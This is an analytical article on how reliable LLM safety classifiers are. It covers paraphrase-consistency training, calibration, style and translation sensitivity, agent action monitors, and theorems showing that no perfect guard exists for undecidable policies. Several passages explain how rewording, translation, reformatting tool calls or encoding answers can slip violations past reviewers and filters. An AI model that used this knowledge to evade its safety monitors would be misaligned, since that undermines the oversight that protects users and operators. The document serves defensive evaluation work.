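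The unsafe groups also seem to have been very small. Pinneri and Louizos don't give their sizes, but the smallest counts that fit the percentages are 5 of 14 answers for Granite Guardian 2B, 7 of 18 for ShieldGemma 9B and 17 of 32 for ShieldGemma 2B, though multiples of these would also fit. Granite Guardian 8B must have judged at least 1,500 answers confidently safe, because a single flip in a smaller group would give a rate above 0.06%.

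Unsafe verdicts were much rarer than safe ones, which may explain part of the gap between the two groups. Nobody labelled these answers as harmful or harmless, and some of the unsafe verdicts were probably false alarms that a new wording could easily remove. The flip rate measures inconsistency, not the share of harmful answers that a reviewer would miss after rewording.

### Training towards one shared score

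To make the reviewers more consistent, Pinneri and Louizos gave each set of paraphrases one target score and trained the reviewer to give every paraphrase that score:

loss = average of |paraphrase's score − target|

This consistency training needs no human labels, because the target comes from the reviewer's own scores, but choosing the target is difficult. Suppose five versions of an answer score 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. The first three scores give a verdict of "unsafe", but the average is 0.55, so training towards the average would teach the reviewer to call all five safe.

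Plain averages pushed scores upwards in the experiment. Some reviewers no longer judged any answer confidently unsafe, and accuracy fell slightly. Their flip rates looked excellent because a reviewer that calls everything safe never changes its verdict. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a model trained only for consistency learned to answer "Yes" to every question about medical images. A second training term that rewarded correct answers prevented this, but it requires labels.

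Pinneri and Louizos instead choose the target according to how the scores are spread:

1. They convert each score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 1.
2. They measure skewness from the quartiles, as (Q3 + Q1 − 2 × median) / (Q3 − Q1).
3. If a few high scores stand out, the target is the 25th percentile. If a few low scores stand out, it is the 75th. If the spread is roughly even, it is the 40th.

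In the example, the skewness is about 0.71, so the high scores stand out and the target is 0.30. Training now teaches the reviewer to call all five versions unsafe.

The same rule can also make a reviewer worse. If the reviewer wrongly passes most versions of a harmful answer and catches only one or two, the target is the 75th percentile, and training teaches the reviewer to pass them all. Without labels, the method can't distinguish an occasional mistake from an occasional correct verdict.

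*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies a similar idea to drafting models. It trains a model to respond to a prompt with distracting additions as it would to the clean prompt. The clean prompt supplies the target, so the method needs no averaging.

### How much the training helped

Pinneri and Louizos's main result is that the average flip rate across the three groups fell for every reviewer. The table also shows the flip rates when answers are split at 0.5, and accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of human-labelled answers.

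| Reviewer | Three-group average | First judged unsafe | First judged safe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
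| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

The three-group average is a poor summary because it gives equal weight to a few dozen unsafe answers and well over a thousand safe ones. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the separate group rates after training also average 27.8%, not the reported 24.7%. Splitting at 0.5 shows a smaller improvement. The flip rate for answers first judged unsafe still fell for all six reviewers, but only from 59% to 50% for Llama Guard 3 8B.

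For answers first judged safe, the flip rate rose for five of the six. The increases were small, but most answers are in this group. With Llama Guard 3 8B, about 24 of 1,500 safe answers would flip instead of 8, which could outweigh the improvement among the unsafe ones.

Each version of a reviewer also sorts the answers by its own scores, so the groups before and after training contain different answers. For Llama Guard 3 1B, the smallest counts that fit the rates for unsafe answers are 31 of 39 before training and 32 of 87 after. If those are the true counts, about as many answers flipped after training as before, and the rate fell because the trained reviewer judged more answers unsafe.

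The gain in accuracy is more convincing because it is based on human labels. It averages about 1.6 percentage points, and only Granite Guardian 2B got slightly worse. But both versions of ShieldGemma were wrong on more than half of the answers even after training, so greater consistency did little to make them useful reviewers.

### Styles that weren't in the training data

To test whether reviewers become consistent only on the kinds of paraphrase they were trained on, Pinneri and Louizos had answers rewritten in four new styles: Shakespearean, legal, overly dramatic and pirate. They conclude that the gains carry over, which is true for answers first judged confidently unsafe. After training, all six reviewers changed their verdict on fewer of those answers, and Llama Guard 3 8B's rate fell from 58% to 37%.

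For answers first judged confidently safe, the results were mixed:

| Reviewer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 13.3% | 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 49.4% | 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 11.5% | 10.2% |

Flips rose for three of the six reviewers, including both sizes of Llama Guard. All the rates are far higher than the rate for ordinary paraphrases, which is under 1%. If the original answers were safe, an operator whose chatbot writes in an unusual style should expect more false alarms, and this training might add to them.

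### Consistency and calibration

A reviewer is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 90% of its verdicts should be right when it is 90% confident. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between the two. Pinneri and Louizos found that consistency training reduced this error for four reviewers. The reduction was 35% for Llama Guard 3 1B and 28% for the 8B version. They describe the improvement as up to 40%, which is more than their tables show. The error rose for both Granite Guardian models, which started out well calibrated. For the smaller one, it rose from 4.7% to 8.9%.

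They also argue that the link works in the other direction, because better calibration reduced flip rates within the three groups. They used temperature scaling, which divides a score's log-odds by a constant *T*. With *T* = 5, the two refusals that scored 0.98 and 0.41 would score 0.69 and 0.48. The scores would be much closer, but the reviewer would still judge the first refusal safe and the second unsafe.

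Temperature scaling can never move a score across 0.5, as Pinneri and Louizos acknowledge, but it lowered the three-group flip rate from 36.1% to 21.1% on average across the six reviewers by moving answers between groups. Consistency training lowered it to 14.9%. The flip rate can therefore drop a lot without any verdict changing, and the case for a two-way link is weak.

Results from a newer reviewer also suggest that consistency and calibration need separate treatment. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a model trained partly to recognise what different kinds of input have in common, with a separate term for calibration. On one test of AI agents, its calibration error was 10.6% without the training on common features and 38.6% when the calibration term was removed as well.

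An operator can also use paraphrases to set the blocking threshold without retraining. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi tested five classifiers, including Llama Guard 4, on paraphrases of harmless prompts from two collections designed to provoke false alarms. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected 5% to 92% of the paraphrases. Setting thresholds from the paraphrase scores brought this range to 11% to 23%, but the share of attacks detected fell from 36–100% to 10–42%.

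### Newer reviewers

All six reviewers in the Qualcomm experiment date from 2024, and none writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, March 2026) tested four larger general-purpose models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on paraphrased answers. On average, their verdicts matched the expected label for 72% of paraphrases from HarmBench and 58% of those from FORTRESS, a test of dangerous misuse.

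Those figures are low, but they are weak evidence about the effect of paraphrasing. The RAND team used only about ten answers from each benchmark, and even with exact copies of the answers, the judges matched the expected label 68% of the time on HarmBench and 83% on FORTRESS. Only the FORTRESS results suggest that rewording made the judges less accurate.

Larger tests in 2026 handled this by measuring how often each reviewer's verdict changes when nothing relevant has changed, which is the reviewer's noise. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) added text that affected only the tone to 600 otherwise unchanged answers. This changed at most 2.1% of any reviewer's correct verdicts, and the reasoning reviewer gpt-oss-safeguard-20b changed no more than its noise would explain. Some other additions had a larger effect on particular reviewers, though not on gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

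Some of the remaining sensitivity to wording may come from training data. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that nearly all refusal-style answers in two widely used training sets were labelled harmless. A reviewer trained on such data can learn to judge answers by familiar phrases instead of their content. Reviewers trained on a more varied set of safe answers depended less on those phrases.

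Translation seems to cause more trouble for reviewers than rewording in the same language. The multilingual reviewer in *HaloGuard 2.0* did much worse in Hindi than in English, and differences in subject matter can't explain the gap because the same 1,709 conversations were used in every language. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested 19 reviewers of AI agents' actions by changing only the user's request. Rewording the request in English changed at most 1.4 percentage points more verdicts than noise did for any general-purpose reviewer. Translating it changed up to 12% of verdicts for small and specialised reviewers, but very few for the strongest models.

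A reviewer can give stable verdicts without understanding the new wording. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in every language, but it also gave them with the request removed, so it evidently didn't need the request for these cases. Reasoning doesn't guarantee stability either. The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts when the only difference was a few spaces.

For agents, the closest parallel to a reworded answer is the same action written in another format. In *ToolRosetta* (2026), Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote agents' actions, such as booking a hotel, as computer commands instead of the usual structured data. The strongest general-purpose reviewers hardly changed, but the false positive rates of four of the five specialised reviewers rose by 21 to 47 percentage points. The fifth, whose developers had trained it on different actions in the same context,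 stayed stable.

A 40-line program that converted the commands back into the usual format eliminated the problem. A program like this can't undo a paraphrase in ordinary prose, but describing the actions in a plain sentence had the smallest effect on reviewers that could read such a sentence.

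## What has been proved about perfect reviewers

Every reviewer tested so far has passed some violations and blocked some good drafts. HaloGuard 2.0, for example, missed nearly a fifth of the unsafe answers on its benchmarks. Better training will presumably lower both error rates, but Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that it can't always bring both to zero. Some rules allow a perfect reviewer, but for others no amount of engineering will produce one.

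### Sound, permissive and exact guards

Amer and colleagues define a policy as a set of forbidden outputs. An output is any finite string of characters, and every string is either forbidden or permitted. A guard is any computer program that takes a request and an output and always returns a verdict, which is either to block or to pass. They then define three kinds of guard:

- A sound guard blocks every forbidden output.
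- A permissive guard passes every permitted output.
- An exact guard does both.

Either of the first two properties is easy to achieve alone, since a guard that blocks everything is sound and a guard that passes everything is permissive.

The theorem also uses the idea of a decidable set. A set of strings is decidable if some algorithm, however slow, can take any string and always finish with the right answer about whether it belongs to the set.

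Suppose the drafting model can produce any string, given the right request and random choices. An exact guard is then possible if and only if the policy is decidable. Under an undecidable policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many outputs, and every sound guard blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

### Why the theorem holds

If the policy is decidable, the guard can simply run the algorithm and block whatever belongs to the forbidden set.

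For the other direction, suppose we have an exact guard and want to know whether a particular string is forbidden. The guard also needs a request, so we go through the combinations of request and random choices until the drafting model produces the string. The search must end because the model can produce every string. Running the guard on that request and string then gives the right verdict, because the guard is exact. This procedure is very slow, but it always finishes with the right answer, so the policy is decidable. An undecidable policy therefore can't have an exact guard.

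A guard for an undecidable policy must make infinitely many errors. If it made only 50, a developer could add a list of those 50 outputs with the correct verdicts, and the patched guard would be exact, which is impossible. The same argument works for any finite number. A sound guard never passes a forbidden output, so all its errors are permitted outputs that it blocks.

The proof applies to any guard that is a computer program. That includes a reviewer that is a language model, however large it is and however long it reasons. It also includes an input filter followed by three reviewers and a vote, since together they form one larger program. A probe also needs the drafting model's activations, but the search that finds the request and the random choices could recompute those activations, so the argument seems to cover probes too. For any reviewer that makes random choices, there is still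 some output on which it is wrong at least half the time.

### A list of phrases and a rule about programs

A list of banned phrases is a decidable policy, because a simple program can read an answer once and determine whether it contains any of them. This program is an exact guard and takes little compute, but it is exact only with respect to the list. A banned answer can be reworded to give the same advice without any of the phrases. The policy then permits it, so the guard is right to pass it.

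A coding assistant might have a rule never to write a program that deletes the customer database when run. To enforce this rule, the guard has to work out from the text what the program will do. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example of how hard this can be. A short program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, still unproved in November 2026, is that no such number exists. The program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, so an exact guard's verdict on it would settle the conjecture.

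The proof that the policy is undecidable uses every program of the form "run this calculation, then delete the database". A single program that depends on an unproved conjecture wouldn't be enough, since somebody might prove the conjecture. Each program of this form is harmful exactly if its calculation finishes, so an exact guard could be used to predict whether any given calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this. If one existed, somebody could write a program that runs the algorithm on itself and then does the opposite of what was predicted, which would make the prediction wrong.

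Running a harmful program for long enough will reveal the harm, but running a safe program may never prove it safe, because the next step could still be harmful.

A time limit makes the rule decidable. To check that a program doesn't delete the database in its first million steps, the operator can run it for a million steps in isolation. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must take about as long on some programs as running them would. A reviewer that reads the code and always answers much faster will therefore be wrong about some programs, unless it sometimes declines to give a verdict.

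### What the theorem leaves open

The result about programs doesn't automatically carry over to ordinary prose, which is what most reviewers read. Amer and colleagues consider harm that an output causes through its reader, but their proof assumes an idealised reader who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They say it is "not a theorem about persuasion". A rule against helping people make poison isn't a definite set of strings until somebody specifies which answers count as help, and whether the policy is decidable depends on that specification. So for most written rules that reviewers apply, the theorem doesn't establish whether a perfect reviewer is possible.

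Real models also stop at a length limit, so they can produce only finitely many outputs. In principle, a guard could look up the correct verdict for each one in a table. For answers of up to 160 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the table would need about 10^800 entries, so nobody will build it. The theorem doesn't rule out a much smaller exact guard for a particular system. Amer and colleagues do rule out, for an undecidable policy, a single algorithm that produces an exact guard for every length limit it is given.

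Most importantly for operators, the theorem sets no minimum average error, because a guard can be wrong about infinitely many strings that no user will ever see. For any policy and any fixed pattern of use, there is a guard that passes nothing forbidden and wrongly blocks fewer than one draft in a million. It blocks everything except a finite list of permitted outputs that covers nearly all the traffic. But building this guard requires knowing which outputs belong on the list.

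### Stopping the action instead of judging the text

A guard checks a program before it runs, while a monitor watches the program's actions and can stop each one before it happens. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can easily enforce some rules that no guard can. For example, no check of a program's text can always determine whether the program will delete the database, but a monitor can block the deletion when the program attempts it. The monitor is exact as long as the operator can name the harmful actions in advance and the monitor can see and stop every action.

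*NOMOS* (2026) describes a practical gate of this kind for AI agents. A language model translates the written policy into rules once, using 40 calls to produce ten rules in one version. The gate then checks each tool call against the rules in 3 microseconds on average. In 122 of 288 attack tests, the agent attempted the call the attacker wanted, and the gate blocked it every time. A language-model reviewer doing the same job needed 347 model calls over 250 simulated tasks, and the number of tasks the agent completed did not differ significantly. The gate depends on the quality of its rules, though, and a mistake in the translation would affect every later decision.

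Monitors lose this advantage when the harm lies in what a message contains. If an agent is about to send an email, the monitor has to judge the text, and an undecidable policy on texts is still undecidable. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives the more everyday example of a rule that depends on whether a text contains personal information. Only a fallible judge can decide that, so the guarantee can't be more reliable than the judge. A monitor has no advantage over an ordinary reviewer when a chatbot's only action is to show text.

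### Filters that have to be fast

A policy can be decidable and still take far too long to check. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves one result about efficient filters for requests and another about efficient filters for answers. Both rely on the cryptographic assumption that some puzzles cannot be solved without a set amount of computing time.

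The first result is that for some language models no efficient input filter exists. People can easily write harmful requests for these models that are indistinguishable from innocent ones to any filter running significantly faster than the model. A second layer that checks the draft answer could still help, since the answer may be openly harmful. Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

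The second result concerns answers whose harm is hard to judge. The paper's example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients. The paper proves that in some settings no efficient output filter can distinguish harmful answers from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the drafting model, so a larger reviewer wouldn't solve the problem.

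These theorems prove that such models can exist, but not that any current chatbot is one. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their first proof may behave in a contrived way. They reply that cryptographic weaknesses that once looked artificial have often led to real attacks. That warning is reasonable, but we can't infer from it how often a real filter would fail. Ball and colleagues also conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't guarantee safety. A probe has some of that access, though the proofs don't show that it would succeed.

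### Judging an answer by its meaning

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues distinguish syntactic rules, which concern a text's form, from semantic rules, which concern its meaning. For programs, they use Rice's theorem to reach the same conclusion as Amer and colleagues. The theorem is that no algorithm can decide nontrivial questions about what programs compute.

They give a separate argument for answers of limited length. If a recipient can decode an answer, the encoded version conveys as much as the plain one, so a rule about meaning should treat the two alike. But a reviewer given only the answer has no way to determine what the recipient can decode. Any harmless-looking string might stand for a forbidden one, so a consistent rule would have to forbid everything or permit everything.

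This is consistent with the point that an exact guard exists whenever outputs have a length limit, because the two results concern different policies. Amer and colleagues fix the forbidden strings in advance. For Glukhov and colleagues, whether a string is forbidden depends on what its recipient knows, which no table of strings can contain.

The argument assumes that the drafting model can carry out any encoding accurately. Glukhov and colleagues noted in 2023 that models often made mistakes in such tasks, but operators can rely on those mistakes much less now. The result also doesn't apply to reviewers that read the request, which may reveal how the user intends to decode the answer. This is another reason to judge the request and answer together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. Glukhov and colleagues also warn that users can combine separately acceptable answers into a forbidden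 one.

### A broader claim with a weaker proof

The US standards agency NIST announced in June 2026 that one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, had proved that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. Taken literally, this can't be right, because a guardrail that blocks every prompt lets no adversarial prompt through. A correct theorem must also require that permitted requests are answered, as Amer and colleagues' theorem does.

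A more serious gap is that the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) doesn't seem to establish that any harmful prompt gets past the guardrails. It shows that for any checker, there is a true statement about a forbidden prompt that the checker can't verify, namely that every algorithm that outputs the prompt is longer than a certain length. A guardrail can block the prompt without verifying this. The proof even assumes there is a way to list the forbidden prompts, because it uses an algorithm that goes through them one by one.

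NIST advises continuing to look for new weaknesses, updating the guardrails and planning for recovery after a failure. This advice is sensible and doesn't depend on the theorem.

### Stating a tolerated error rate

Amer and colleagues think that a rule such as "the system must never output X", with X defined by meaning or effect, should instead state a tolerated error rate for a specific use and adversary. For customer-service traffic, an operator might require a reviewer to approve at most 1% of violating drafts and flag at most 0.1% of acceptable ones, and set a separate limit for tests by paid attackers.

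A limit on the miss rate can be tested, unlike a requirement that the reviewer never miss a violation. A reviewer that missed 1% of violations would have only about a 5% chance of catching all 300 in a representative sample, so a perfect score on such a sample is decent evidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

The adversary needs a separate limit because average error can hide the cost of deliberate misuse. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound:

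expected loss per use ≥ share of uses by an adversary × adversary's success rate × smallest loss from a success

If one use in 10,000 comes from an adversary who succeeds 5% of the time, and each success causes at least $100,000 of damage, the expected loss is at least $500,000 per million uses. A reviewer with a very low average error rate could still allow losses this large.

The limit on false alarms also matters for safety, because a reviewer that blocks too much may withhold a warning or a remedy. In Microsoft's rewriting test, for instance, some replacement answers left out the crisis hotlines that the originals included.

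Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest that we can infer little about ordinary traffic from worst-case theorems. He generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and tested each by running it for a fixed number of steps. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 128-step test missed none, whatever the program's length. He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical". Random programs are a poor model of what people ask a coding assistant to write, and he excluded programs whose behaviour his methods couldn't settle, which may include the hardest cases. Even so, the results show that an undecidable rule can be easy to check nearly all the time.

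The objection is right about the theorem, but the advice mostly still holds. Reviewers also make measurable errors on decidable policies, and the loss formula applies there too, so operators would need to state error rates even without a proof. For undecidable policies, the theorem also implies that an operator shouldn't expect a later version of the reviewer to make "never" achievable without blocking some permitted outputs.

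An operator who can't accept any misses can still choose a stricter rule that is easy to check, but that causes more false alarms. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier does this by admitting only extension programs that it can prove safe. False alarms can be common under such rules. In Pérez-Acle's tests on tiny abstract machines, a rule that rejected any machine containing the forbidden action never admitted a harmful one, but it admitted only 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

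Sometimes the operator can also reword the requirement so that a visible action demonstrates compliance. For example, a short record can show that a program called an audit function before it wrote anything, whereas no finite record can show that it will never leak data.
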